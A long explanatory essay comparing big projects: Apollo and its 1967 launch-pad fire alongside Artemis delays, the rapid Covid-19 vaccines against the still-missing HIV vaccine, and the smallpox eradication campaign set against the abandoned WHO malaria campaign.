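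Astronauts rehearsed for Apollo in Earth orbit aboard Gemini, a two-seat spacecraft that made ten crewed flights in 1965 and 1966. One crew stayed up for two weeks, longer than a lunar mission would last. In December 1965 two Gemini craft met in orbit, and in March 1966 another docked with an uncrewed target. A faulty thruster then sent that Gemini into a dangerous spin, and the crew had to return early. By the end of the series, rendezvous had become routine enough to rely on near the Moon.

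### The fire on the launch pad

On 27 January 1967, a few weeks before the first planned crewed Apollo flight, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing the countdown inside their spacecraft in Florida. The rocket had no fuel in it, and nobody had classed the test as hazardous. But the cabin was full of pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above the pressure outside. That is more than five times as much oxygen as ordinary air contains, and many materials that are hard to light in air burn fiercely in it.

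At 6.31 pm the crew reported a fire. Rising pressure burst the cabin about 15 seconds later, and toxic gases killed all three men. The hatch opened inwards, and Seamans puts the force holding it shut at four tons. Opening it took at least 90 seconds even in normal conditions. NASA had considered a quicker hatch but worried that it might open by accident in space. According to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), rescuers took nearly five minutes to get the hatches off, and the first firemen arrived about four minutes after that.

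President Johnson let NASA investigate itself, which led to suspicions of a cover-up. Most members of the review board worked for the agency. Seamans defends the decision on the grounds that presidential commissions often took more than a year, while the board took just over two months. The board's investigators took the spacecraft apart and set fire to a full-scale copy. *Moonport*, NASA's history of the launch site, quotes a magazine report that the test fire matched the real one almost to the second.

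The board never identified the source of ignition with certainty, but its *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* named an electrical arc near the cabin floor as the most probable cause. The board also criticised faulty wiring, leaking flammable coolant, and the amount of combustible material close to possible sparks. The senators accepted the inquiry as objective because it was so critical of NASA's own management.

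### How far the schedule was to blame

The contractor, North American Aviation, had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering orders not yet carried out, and 623 more followed. The evening before the test, staff received 209 pages of revised instructions. The Apollo 204 Review Board concluded that the late changes had not caused the accident, although they left people too little time to learn the procedure. The deadline had also forced NASA to begin an improved spacecraft, Block II, before finishing and testing Block I, the version that burned, according to American Spacecraft's *Command Modules and Program Changes*.

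Webb gave the most damaging evidence. He told the senators in November 1967 that some of the new safety changes used knowledge NASA already had at the time of the fire but could not apply "without major change in the whole schedule". He gave the removal of combustible material from the cabin as an example of the changes, but did not make clear whether it was one that NASA had put off.

Schedule pressure does not explain why nobody recognised the danger. NASA had tested and flown its Mercury and Gemini spacecraft with pure oxygen, and officials thought they had eliminated every source of ignition. They had research on oxygen fires, some of which NASA had commissioned. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences blamed overconfidence and complacency for the failure. Two days after the Apollo fire, another fire killed two airmen in an Air Force oxygen chamber in Texas, so the mistake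 was not unique to the Moon programme. The deadline probably delayed some safety improvements, but a slower programme could easily have run the same test.

NASA had also received warnings about its contractor, North American. In late 1965 a team under Apollo's director, Samuel Phillips, had severely criticised the company's management, but NASA did not tell the Senate committee about the criticism. NASA officials testified that those problems had nothing to do with the fire. Two senators, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, feared that the shortcomings might never have become known without the disaster.

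### A safety pause inside a race

NASA decided to fly astronauts only in Block II spacecraft. Engineers strictly limited the flammable material in the cabin and where it could be placed, which the senators considered the most important change. They also designed a quick-opening hatch, provided a fire extinguisher and emergency oxygen, and made it easier to escape from the launch tower. NASA set up a separate flight safety office and required emergency training for test crews.

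Choosing the cabin atmosphere was harder. Adding nitrogen would reduce the risk of fire, but astronauts breathing the mixture could suffer the bends if the cabin suddenly lost pressure in space. NASA kept pure oxygen for the flight, at only 5 pounds per square inch, and eventually used 60 percent oxygen and 40 percent nitrogen on the launch pad.

The redesign took much longer than NASA expected. In May 1967 Mueller forecast a first crewed flight in about March 1968, but Apollo 7 did not fly until October 1968. The programme's estimated cost rose by $472 million, or about 2 percent. The senators supported the delay but disagreed about the deadline. The committee called the date essential to good management, because without it the work would keep taking more time and money. Brooke and Percy called the goal "more incentive than directive" and thought a landing in the 1970s would not be a disaster.

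NASA still met the date partly because only the crewed flights had stopped. Work on the rocket and the lander continued, and both flew without crews during the pause. Webb's extra two years were also crucial, because NASA could not have met the original 1967 target. In August 1968, with the lander behind schedule, Low proposed sending Apollo 8 to the Moon without one. Its crew orbited the Moon that December. Two more crewed flights tested the lander, and Apollo 11 landed nine months after Apollo 7. NASA had told the senators that it could meet the deadline if one of the first nine Saturn V flights achieved the landing, and Apollo 11 was the sixth.

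The pause did little harm to NASA's position in the race because the Soviets soon had to stop as well, which NASA could not have counted on when it grounded its own crews. In April 1967 the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when Soyuz 1's parachute failed, and no Soviet crew flew for the next 18 months.

### The Soviet N1

The Soviet government approved a crewed landing only in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. Sergei Korolev, the program's chief designer, had quarrelled with the country's leading engine designer over fuel and turned to a maker of aircraft engines instead. The resulting engines were smaller, so the first stage of his N1 rocket needed 30 of them, while the Saturn V's first stage used five larger ones. Korolev died in January 1966, years before the N1's first flight.

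The Soviet N1 Moon rocket also flew with all its stages from the start, but without the ground tests that made this a reasonable gamble for NASA. American engineers fired complete Saturn stages on test stands, but the Soviets never built a stand for the N1's first stage, so its 30 engines ran together for the first time in flight. All four launches, between February 1969 and November 1972, failed while that stage was firing. The second rocket fell back and wrecked its launch pad 17 days before Apollo 11 landed. Wall's *Why JFK Believed His Bold Moonshot Could Actually Happen* reports the historian Roger Launius's view that some earlier Soviet firsts had also been rushed.

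### NASA's return to the Moon

NASA's current lunar programme, Artemis, originally aimed to land astronauts in 2024. IFLScience's *Artemis III has already been pushed back to late 2027* reports that the date moved to 2025, then 2026, then mid-2027. In February 2026, NASA turned Artemis III, the planned landing mission, into a docking test in Earth orbit and moved the landing to Artemis IV in 2028 (NASA, 2026). The Artemis II crew flew around the Moon that April without landing.

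That date may also slip. In September 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told staff that Artemis III was about three months late and would fly in summer 2027 at the earliest (Sauers, 2026, *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028*). In October NASA was still aiming for a landing by the end of 2028 (Aviation Week, 2026, *NASA Updates Human Moon Mission Plans*). It will choose between landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin after testing them (CBS News, 2026, *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*). A lander must also touch down and return without a crew before astronauts can use it (Scientific American). Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket exploded earlier in the year, and *NASA head urges new launcher for Blue Origin's moon landers* (Spaceflight Now, 2026) describes the search for a replacement.

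The 2024 target was never realistic for the lander. NASA awarded the first lander contract only in 2021, which left three years (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III*, 2026). Apollo's lander took more than six years from contract to Moon landing, even with far more generous funding. NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman also blames bureaucracy and poor priorities (Cowing, *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*, 2026). He expects China to be able to land astronauts within three years.

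### Why the problem was tractable

Landing on the Moon was easier than solving many social problems, a contrast the economist Richard Nelson later examined. One reason was that everyone could agree that success meant landing astronauts and bringing them home alive. Another was that the physics was known, so engineers could calculate the forces and fuel for a flight before building anything. They could also send cheap probes to settle many of the remaining questions. In June 1966 the robotic lander Surveyor 1 showed that the lunar surface would support a spacecraft.

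Apollo also had a single customer, NASA, which set the requirements, paid the contractors and inspected their work, so it could ground every crew at once and order a redesign. In the Soviet program, Korolev had to compete with rival designers for money and political support.

Finally, NASA could try repeatedly and learn from failures. Seamans recalls that about 55 percent of its missions succeeded in the early 1960s and 80 percent by the middle of the decade. Artemis has flown much less often, with more than three years between its first two flights. But repeated trials helped only when engineers looked for the right danger. Years of safe tests in pure oxygen had persuaded them that the January 1967 test would be safe too.

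## Vaccines against Covid-19 and HIV: one made in a year, one still missing after forty

American regulators authorised two Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus. HIV still has no vaccine more than forty years after its discovery. Much the same scientific community worked on both problems, so a lack of talent explains little of the difference. For example, the Vaccine Research Center at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was founded in the late 1990s mainly to work on HIV, and later helped to design Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine.

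### From genome to vaccine in eleven months

Coronaviruses enter human cells using a spike protein on their surface, and the Covid-19 vaccines train the immune system to recognise it. Many older vaccines contain a killed or weakened virus that manufacturers must first grow. Moderna's vaccine instead contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making the spike, and the recipient's own cells follow them. Its designers needed only the virus's genetic sequence, and they finished the design two days after the sequence was published on 11 January 2020.

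Testing took nearly all the remaining time. Vaccine trials usually have three phases, starting with safety tests in a few dozen people and ending with a comparison against a placebo in thousands. According to *Potential of Immune-Related Therapy in COVID-19*, Moderna's first phase began on 16 March and its second, with 600 volunteers, on 29 May. The third began on 27 July and enrolled 30,000. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech started a large trial of their own mRNA vaccine the same day.

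Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November. By the final analysis, 8 vaccinated volunteers had fallen ill with Covid-19, compared with 162 in a placebo group of about the same size. Efficacy is the proportion of cases that a vaccine prevents, here 1 − 8/162, or about 95 percent. The trial needed only 170 cases among some 40,000 people, and these occurred within four months because the pandemic was spreading so fast.

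### The decades behind a two-day design

Ordinary mRNA made in a laboratory sets off inflammation, and cells then produce little protein from it. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania reported that replacing one of mRNA's four building blocks with a modified version largely avoids this reaction. Other researchers spent years developing lipid nanoparticles, tiny fat droplets that carry the fragile mRNA into cells.

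The spike protein posed a separate problem, because it changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell, and antibodies work best against the earlier shape. By 2017 Barney Graham of the Vaccine Research Center, Jason McLellan and their colleagues had found a way to hold the spike of a related coronavirus, MERS, in that shape. They replaced two of its amino acids with proline, which is unusually rigid. Moderna's vaccine includes two such prolines, as *An Appraisal of the Current Scenario in Vaccine Research for COVID-19* describes.

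CureVac, another German company, had also worked on mRNA for years but did not use the modified building block. Its Covid-19 vaccine was only 48 percent effective in 2021, and the company withdrew it. CureVac also used a lower dose and faced newer variants, so the chemistry may not fully explain the result.

### What Operation Warp Speed paid for

On 15 May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a crash programme to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. By the end of 2020 it had committed about $13 billion, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by GAO, Congress's auditors. Like the Manhattan Project, it backed several methods at once. Pfizer and Moderna used mRNA. Janssen and AstraZeneca put the gene for the spike protein into a harmless adenovirus, a relative of viruses that cause colds. Novavax and a partnership of Sanofi and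 GSK used the purified protein itself, the only one of the three methods already used in vaccines licensed in the United States.

GAO found that the companies generally followed the traditional steps but overlapped or shortened them.

| Step | Usual practice | Covid-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Animal safety studies | Finished before human trials | At least half the companies ran some of them alongside human trials or relied on earlier vaccines of the same type |
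| Choosing a dose | Find the lowest that works | One company chose a dose likely to work and left the minimum for later |
| Review between phases 2 and 3 | About six months at one company | Three weeks at the same company |
| Trial phases | Mostly one after another | Phase 3 began before phase 1 had finished |
| Large-scale production | Mostly after successful trials | During the trials |
| Safety follow-up before the regulator's decision | At least six months | About two months |

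Companies normally work in sequence, partly to avoid paying for a large trial or a factory for a vaccine that fails an earlier test. Public funding made it easier to take that financial risk. The shorter follow-up, however, left regulators with less evidence about safety. They accepted this partly because most side effects appear within six weeks of vaccination.

Production was harder to speed up. The government gave 18 supply contracts priority over other orders and had Army engineers oversee factory expansions. Even so, one manufacturer waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to arrive within a week. By the end of January 2021, the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the target.

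It is unclear how much the programme sped up the first vaccine. Pfizer took no American money for development, although it signed a $1.95 billion contract in July 2020 to supply doses if its vaccine succeeded. Its partner BioNTech had begun work in January and received German government support. Moderna depended much more on the American government, which gave it nearly $1 billion for development. Without Operation Warp Speed, Americans would probably still have had one vaccine around the end of 2020, but fewer doses and perhaps no second vaccine for some time.

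Backing several candidates was sensible, because many failed or fell behind. Sanofi and GSK's first version produced a weak response in older people, and by January 2021 it was the only one of the six not yet in a phase 3 trial. AstraZeneca's vaccine was widely used elsewhere but never received US authorisation. Outside the six, Merck, one of the world's largest vaccine makers, dropped both of its candidates in January 2021 because they produced weaker immune responses than infection did. The University of Queensland stopped its trial because its vaccine used a fragment of an HIV protein to hold the spike in shape, which caused volunteers to test falsely positive for HIV.

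### How many deaths the vaccines prevented

The main estimates of how many deaths Covid-19 vaccines prevented differ by a factor of eight. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) modelled 185 countries and territories, excluding China, for the year from 8 December 2020. It estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths when the model was fitted to officially reported Covid-19 deaths, and 19.8 million when it was fitted to excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. Many poor countries record only a fraction of their deaths, so the second method captures more of the pandemic's toll.

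Both figures depend on assumptions about what would have happened without vaccines. Watson and colleagues assumed that the underlying rate of transmission in each country would have followed the same course. But many governments lifted restrictions because people had been vaccinated. Without vaccines, they would probably have kept some restrictions longer, and people would have been more careful, so the model probably overstates the benefit.

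*Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier studies for relying on strong assumptions. Its main estimate, as reported by HealthDay (2025), is that Covid-19 vaccines prevented 2.5 million deaths by October 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. The main estimate equals one death prevented for every 5,400 doses.

The difference in period cannot explain the gap, since the lower estimate covers nearly four years. The benefit to unvaccinated people from reduced spread cannot explain it either, because Watson's team attributed 15.5 million of their 19.8 million deaths prevented to the direct protection of those vaccinated, still six times the lower estimate. The number of doses is well documented, so the disagreement must be mainly about how many people would have caught the virus, how many of them would have died, and how well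 the vaccines prevented death. John Ioannidis has generally estimated lower fatality rates than other researchers. The true figure may well lie between the two estimates.

### Whether challenge trials would have saved time

Some people thought the vaccines could have come sooner. *We desperately need to talk more about human challenge trials*, a forum post from December 2020, complained that the world had waited almost a year to test a vaccine designed in two days. In a challenge trial, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them. This can produce an answer in weeks, from far fewer people than a conventional trial, which has to recruit tens of thousands and wait for a few of them to catch the disease. Freethink's *Volunteers were purposefully infected with COVID-19. Was it worth it?* recounts that the bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter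 Smith proposed challenge trials for Covid-19 in early 2020.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that faster challenge trials could have brought the vaccines forward by a few months, which looks optimistic. Pfizer's large trial took only 15 weeks to produce its first results, and regulators would still have wanted safety data from thousands of people. Researchers would also have needed time to grow a suitable batch of the virus and find a dose that infected people without making them seriously ill. Besides, very few doses were available in autumn 2020. A gain of a month or so seems more realistic, though even that could have saved many thousands of lives.

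Opponents doubted that challenge trials were needed. Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2020) included the argument that, with close to 100,000 new cases a day worldwide, ordinary trials would easily find enough infections. The results that autumn bore this out. In Fortune (2020), the immunologist John Moore questioned how tests on healthy young volunteers would help older people, who were most at risk. Matt Memoli, a virologist at the NIH, had already answered this objection, saying that conventional trials also include too few older people and that measuring immune responses in the young could help researchers extrapolate to older people. There was also no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill, and a death might have damaged public trust in vaccines.

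Britain announced a challenge study in October 2020 and infected the first volunteer in March 2021, when several vaccines were already in use. To find a suitable dose, the study exposed 36 unvaccinated people aged 18 to 29 to the virus, and none became seriously ill. Researchers learned about the course of infection and immune responses, but Undark's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19* (2025) reported that sceptics still doubted the knowledge was worth the risk.

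AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* treats the delay as a case of restraint and attributes it to medical ethics, enforced by the review boards that must approve research on people. Opponents of challenge trials often cite past abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which US officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. The restraint was only partial, since researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018. AI Impacts also questions how strongly anyone was tempted. Pfizer and Moderna would probably have sold about as many doses with or without challenge trials, and a company that infected volunteers without approval might not have survived the scandal. The case is therefore better evidence of a society forgoing a public benefit than of a company forgoing profit.

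### The swine flu campaign of 1976

The United States had already learned that a vaccination campaign can move too fast. In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a new influenza virus resembling the one believed to have caused the 1918 pandemic. Tests suggested that it had infected about 200 others at the base. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American before winter, and Congress provided $135 million. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, so in August Congress made the government liable for any injuries.

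Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people in ten weeks, but the virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. Doctors meanwhile reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. The vaccine appeared to cause about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or several hundred cases. That risk would have been small compared with the danger of a pandemic like that of 1918, but without a pandemic the vaccine had no benefit to outweigh it. The government suspended the campaign on 16 December.

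Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government in 1978, criticised officials for treating the production and use of the vaccine as a single decision. The government could have produced the vaccine in the spring, stored it, and waited to see whether the virus spread. Waiting was also risky, because influenza can cross a country faster than a health service can vaccinate people. But officials never set a point at which to reconsider, even as months passed without new cases. Officials in 2020 did not face the same uncertainty, because the pandemic had already arrived.

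### The forecast of 1984

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that Robert Gallo's laboratory at the NIH had found the probable cause of AIDS. French scientists had isolated the same virus the year before. Heckler hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in about two years", according to the text that a British official circulated a few weeks later (McGinnis, 1984, *Letter from K M McGinnis to colleagues*). MIT Technology Review reports that the science journalist Judith Randal expressed doubts at the time.

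Later accounts often make the forecast sound bolder than it was. The Office of NIH History's *In Their Own Words*, for example, reports that Heckler hoped a vaccine could be "produced" within two years. Her actual forecast, that a vaccine would be ready for testing by then, was off by only about a year. The first small safety trial began in 1987, but the first trial large enough to show whether a vaccine worked did not start until 1998. Heckler later admitted, in an interview quoted by National History Day, that she had misjudged the matter, and said the two-year figure had come from Gallo.

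### Why HIV is harder

Most people who catch Covid-19 recover because their immune systems clear the virus, so a vaccine only has to prompt a similar response in advance. The immune system almost never clears HIV, so vaccine designers have no natural recovery to imitate.

HIV inserts its genes into the DNA of the cells it infects. Some of these are long-lived immune cells in which the virus can remain inactive for years, out of reach of antibodies and drugs. *Clinical immunogenicity assessment of HIV/AIDS vaccines* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this reservoir a half-life of 44 months, so drugs would need more than 70 years to eliminate it. A vaccine therefore has to stop the virus almost immediately. HIV also destroys CD4 T cells, which coordinate the immune response.

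HIV is also extremely variable. An untreated patient produces around ten billion new virus particles a day, with many copying errors. Genetic differences reach 15 percent within a single subtype and 40 percent between subtypes, according to *Nucleic Acid Vaccines Encoding Proteins and Virus-like Particles for HIV Prevention*. The first Covid-19 vaccines, by contrast, used the spike of one early strain and still worked against the others circulating in 2020.

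HIV's surface protein, Env, is also a difficult target for antibodies. The aidsmap article *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026) explains that Env's most conspicuous parts change easily, so antibodies against them work on few other strains. The parts that cannot change lie under a layer of sugar molecules or are exposed only briefly. Some infected people eventually make broadly neutralising antibodies, which attack these stable parts and work against many strains. But this usually takes years, by which time the infection is permanent.

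### Four decades of trials

No blood test can reliably predict whether a vaccine will protect people from HIV, so each promising idea needs a trial with thousands of volunteers. HIV also spreads more slowly than Covid-19, so each trial takes years. The main trials are below, with most figures from Yu and colleagues and *Navigating the Complexities of HIV Vaccine Development*.

| Trial | Participants | Approach | Efficacy |
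|---|---|---|---|
| VAX004, 1998–2003 | About 5,400 people, mostly gay and bisexual men, in North America and the Netherlands | Env protein, to produce antibodies | 6%, not significant |
| VAX003, 1998–2003 | People who inject drugs in Thailand | Env protein | None |
| STEP, 2004–2007 | Mainly men who have sex with men | Adenovirus carrying internal HIV genes, to produce T cells | None; more infections in some vaccinated men |
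| Phambili, 2007 | Adults in South Africa | Same vaccine as STEP | Stopped after the STEP results |
| RV144, 2003–2009 | 16,402 adults in Thailand | Canarypox virus carrying HIV genes, then Env protein | 31% |
| HVTN 505, 2009–2013 | Men and transgender women who have sex with men | DNA, then an adenovirus | None |
| Uhambo, 2016–2020 | 5,407 adults in South Africa | RV144's method, adapted to the local subtype | None |
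| Imbokodo, 2017–2021 | 2,636 women in southern Africa | Adenovirus carrying a mosaic of HIV strains, then Env protein | 14% or 25% in different analyses, neither significant |
| Mosaico, 2019–2023 | 3,900 men and transgender people in the Americas and Europe | Similar to Imbokodo | None |

HIV vaccine researchers first tried to produce antibodies, then T cells that kill infected cells, and then both together. The STEP trial harmed some participants. Uncircumcised men who were already immune to the adenovirus used in the vaccine became infected with HIV more often if they were vaccinated, possibly because the vaccine activated the cells that HIV attacks.

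RV144 is the only HIV vaccine trial with a positive result, but that result is fragile. *Progress and Recent Developments in HIV Vaccine Research* reports 51 infections among 8,197 vaccinated people and 74 among 8,198 who received a placebo, an efficacy of 31 percent with a confidence interval of 1 to 52 percent. The result was statistically significant in only one of three analyses, the one that excluded seven people who were already infected when they joined (*Recent key advances in human immunodeficiency virus medicine and implications for China*).

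Uhambo tested a similar vaccine in South Africa and found no protection. Genoveffa Franchini of the US National Cancer Institute has suggested that this was because Uhambo's vaccine contained a different adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. The response was stronger overall but less focused on the part of Env that seemed to matter in Thailand. But Uhambo also used proteins from another HIV subtype and added booster doses. It is also quite possible that RV144's vaccine never worked and the trial's result was due to chance.

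The closest comparison between the two diseases comes from Janssen, which used the same type of adenovirus, Ad26, in its Covid-19 vaccine and in the HIV vaccines tested in Imbokodo and Mosaico. Regulators authorised the Covid-19 vaccine in February 2021 after a successful trial. Imbokodo failed that August, although its vaccine had protected monkeys and produced strong immune responses in people.

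### Where vaccine research stands in 2026

Most researchers now aim for broadly neutralising antibodies. The two AMP trials, which ran from 2016 to 2021, tested whether one of these antibodies, VRC01, prevents infection when given through a drip every eight weeks. It prevented 75 percent of infections with strains sensitive to it, but only about 30 percent of circulating strains were, so it did not significantly reduce infections overall. A successful vaccine would probably have to prompt the body to make several kinds of these antibodies at once.

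The leading method is called germline targeting. Only a few of a person's B cells, the cells that make antibodies, can develop into cells that produce broadly neutralising antibodies. A first injection activates these rare cells, and later injections with different versions of Env guide their mutations toward producing those antibodies. Small trials in people have shown that the first steps work, including with vaccines made using mRNA, which lets researchers produce new versions quickly.

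In July 2026 an American team reported broadly neutralising antibodies in about 44 percent of vaccinated macaques, after 14 years of work (Pandey, in *Experimental HIV Vaccine Shows Breakthrough Promise In Primate Study*). This is progress, but researchers have drawn wrong conclusions from monkey results before, and nobody has tested a complete sequence of this kind in a large human trial. The main international AIDS conference that summer brought few other breakthroughs, according to aidsmap's *'We finally understand what we have to do'* (2026).

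### Preventing HIV without a vaccine

Meanwhile, drugs have done much of what people wanted a vaccine to do. Lenacapavir, made by the American company Gilead, attaches to the shell around HIV's genes and stops the virus from multiplying. An injection under the skin releases the drug slowly over six months. In a trial in South Africa and Uganda, reported in 2024, none of the 2,134 young women who received it became infected. The Global Fund's *Prevention Breakthrough* (2026) describes it as nearly 100 percent effective.

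Lenacapavir acts on the virus directly, so it does not depend on the immune system learning to recognise HIV. But people must return for another dose every six months to stay protected, so the drug is more expensive and harder to deliver than a vaccine with lasting effects would be. UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026) reports that 175,000 people in nine African countries had received lenacapavir by October 2026. Generic versions should cost $40 a year in eligible lower-income countries from 2027, and the first shipments reached Zambia in November 2026 (Brunet 2026, in *Global Health Watch*). But international aid for HIV fell by 18 percent in 2025, and community organisations that reach the people most at risk were among the first to lose funding.

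## Smallpox and malaria: one eradication campaign finished, one abandoned

In 1955 the World Health Organization (WHO) set out to eradicate malaria, which meant permanently reducing it to zero cases worldwide so that countries could stop protecting themselves against it. In 1969 the WHO accepted that many countries could not eliminate the disease any time soon. Its intensified campaign against smallpox began in 1967 with a ten-year goal, and the last natural case occurred in October 1977. Unlike the efforts against Covid-19 and HIV, which needed new vaccines, both WHO campaigns began with tools that already worked in some countries, and the difficulty was making them work everywhere.

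### A malaria campaign built on DDT

Malaria parasites spread through the bites of *Anopheles* mosquitoes, many of which rest on the walls of houses after feeding. In the 1930s health workers began killing them there with pyrethrum, an insecticide they had to spray every week. DDT, which the US Army first used against malaria in the Second World War, kept killing mosquitoes for six months or more after spraying. A team could therefore protect a large rural area by visiting each house once or twice a year.

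Mathematics supported this approach. After a mosquito bites an infected person, the parasite must develop for roughly ten days before the mosquito can infect anyone else. If 90 percent of mosquitoes survive each day, 35 percent live that long (0.9¹⁰). If spraying lowers daily survival to 70 percent, only 3 percent do. If draining marshes halved the number of mosquitoes, it would only halve the number able to spread malaria. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) reports that the malariologist George Macdonald's model of this effect strengthened the case for eradication.

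The planners expected spraying to be temporary, because once people stopped passing malaria on, the parasites would eventually die out in those who still carried them. An official at UNICEF, the UN children's fund, described a campaign of four or five years followed by three years of consolidation, when health workers would look for the last cases. Supporters argued that this would cost less in the long run than controlling malaria indefinitely. Mosquitoes in Greece had developed resistance to DDT by 1951, and supporters also wanted to finish before the insecticide failed elsewhere.

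Critics doubted that the plan could work in regions with poor roads and no health services. They also warned that people would lose their immunity to malaria and be in greater danger if the spraying lapsed. Nobody knew how to stop transmission in tropical Africa, and the campaign left most of the region out.

WHO's experts nevertheless believed they knew all they needed to. Donald Henderson, the American epidemiologist who later ran the smallpox campaign, recalled that every national malaria programme had to follow the same manual, down to the charts on office walls. Research practically stopped, according to Henderson, in *Eradication*. WHO also dropped older measures such as draining marshes, and international money went only to countries that adopted its methods.

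### Resistance, lost funding and retreat

The early gains were large. In Brazil, annual cases fell from 6 million to 37,000, according to *Short History of Malaria and Its Eradication in Italy*. *The Global Health System* counts 25 countries where the campaign had considerable success, mostly islands or relatively rich nations. But Nájera's team points out that malaria retreated mostly from places that already had good control programmes, so some of these countries might have eliminated it anyway.

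Meanwhile, more mosquitoes became resistant to DDT, and in southern Mexico they learned to avoid sprayed surfaces. The parasites also became resistant to chloroquine, the main malaria drug. Doctors in Venezuela and Thailand reported treatment failures in the late 1950s, and researchers confirmed resistance in 1960. The campaign's managers largely ignored the resistance to chloroquine because they were relying on spraying. They officially recognised some regions as "problem areas" only in the mid-1960s.

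The United States had supplied more than 85 percent of WHO's special malaria fund, but it stopped contributing in 1963, about when a country that had started in 1955 should have been finishing under the original schedule. After that, WHO could give countries much less technical help. Total spending on the campaign still exceeded $2.5 billion between 1957 and 1975, according to *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013).

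In 1969 WHO's member states decided that countries where eradication was not yet feasible should control malaria instead. They kept eradication as the ultimate goal, but much of the remaining support soon disappeared. UNICEF and other agencies moved their money to general health services, and the oil crisis made insecticides more expensive. Severe epidemics followed in the Indian subcontinent and Turkey in the mid-1970s. From 1975 to 1994 foreign donors gave less than $20 million a year for malaria control.

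### Sri Lanka's 17 cases

Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, nearly eliminated malaria. An epidemic in 1934–35 had killed about 80,000 people there. The country began spraying DDT in 1945 and had 91,990 cases in 1953, according to *Malaria Control and Elimination in Sri Lanka*. Officials cut back the spraying in 1954 but soon resumed it because cases were rising. The country joined the WHO campaign in 1958, and in 1963 it recorded 17 cases, 11 of them in people infected abroad.

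Sri Lanka stopped routine spraying in 1964. *Analysis of Historical Trends and Recent Elimination of Malaria from Sri Lanka* blames complacent officials for a "disastrous mistake". That is a little unfair, because WHO's plan called for countries to stop spraying at this stage. Its experts had suggested a threshold of 0.1 cases per 1,000 people a year, and Sri Lanka was far below that. They had also advised countries to consider whether health services could find the remaining cases, but campaign managers tended to look only at the case rate.

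Sri Lanka's surveillance was the more serious failure. Nájera and colleagues found that officials did not react to four years of clear deterioration and ignored three decades of evidence that epidemics returned at regular intervals. Sri Lanka recorded 800 cases between July and September 1967. The infection then spread through places that drew people from across the country, including a gem-mining centre and a pilgrimage site. Estimates for 1967–68 range from 500,000 to 1.5 million cases, according to *Contextualizing Public Health Interventions in Eliminating Endemic Diseases*. Only 58 people are known to have died, probably because most patients had *Plasmodium vivax*, a less deadly species of the parasite.

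The spray teams returned, but many mosquitoes were now resistant to DDT (*Prevention of re-establishment of malaria*). *Epochal changes in the association between malaria epidemics and El Niño* lists 537,700 registered cases in 1969, 400,700 in 1975 and 680,000 in 1987. Sri Lanka had its last local case in October 2012 (Cousins 2017, *Sri Lankans vigilant after bidding farewell to malaria*), almost half a century after the relapse.

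### How the smallpox campaign began

The Soviet Union proposed eradicating smallpox in 1958, soon after rejoining WHO following several years away. The other members agreed in 1959, but they provided little money or staff, and progress was slow. In 1966, after three days of debate, the members approved a ten-year plan with 60 votes, two more than it needed. The plan provided $2.4 million a year from WHO's budget. Smallpox was then infecting 10 to 15 million people a year in 31 countries and killing 1.5 to 2 million of them.

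The malaria campaign's difficulties had made many people doubt that any disease could be eradicated. WHO's director-general, Marcelino Candau, was so sure the smallpox campaign would fail that he wanted an American in charge to take the blame, according to Cohen (2019) in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*. UNICEF refused to contribute. In the first seven years, cash donations to WHO for smallpox totaled only $79,500.

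The campaign survived partly because both superpowers supported it. The Soviet Union and the United States supplied most of the 407 million vaccine doses that countries donated. The United States also paid for most of a programme in West and Central Africa, which had a planned budget of $35 million over five years. Both countries stood to gain from eradication, because they had to keep vaccinating their own people for as long as smallpox existed anywhere.

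### From mass vaccination to finding cases

By the 1950s smallpox vaccine had existed for more than 150 years, but much of it was useless by the time it reached a tropical village. That decade, Leslie Collier of the Lister Institute in London developed a practical way to freeze-dry the vaccine that let it survive for more than a month at 37°C. Few laboratories used the method properly, and when WHO began independent testing, most batches failed. WHO experts wrote a production manual and visited laboratories, and the share of batches that met the standard rose from 31 percent in 1967 to 96 percent in 1976.

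A new bifurcated needle made the vaccine easier to use. It held a drop of vaccine between two prongs, and the vaccinator pricked the skin with it several times. This took a quarter of the usual dose. A vaccinator could learn the technique in 15 minutes and vaccinate about 500 people a day, and more than 95 percent of the vaccinations took effect.

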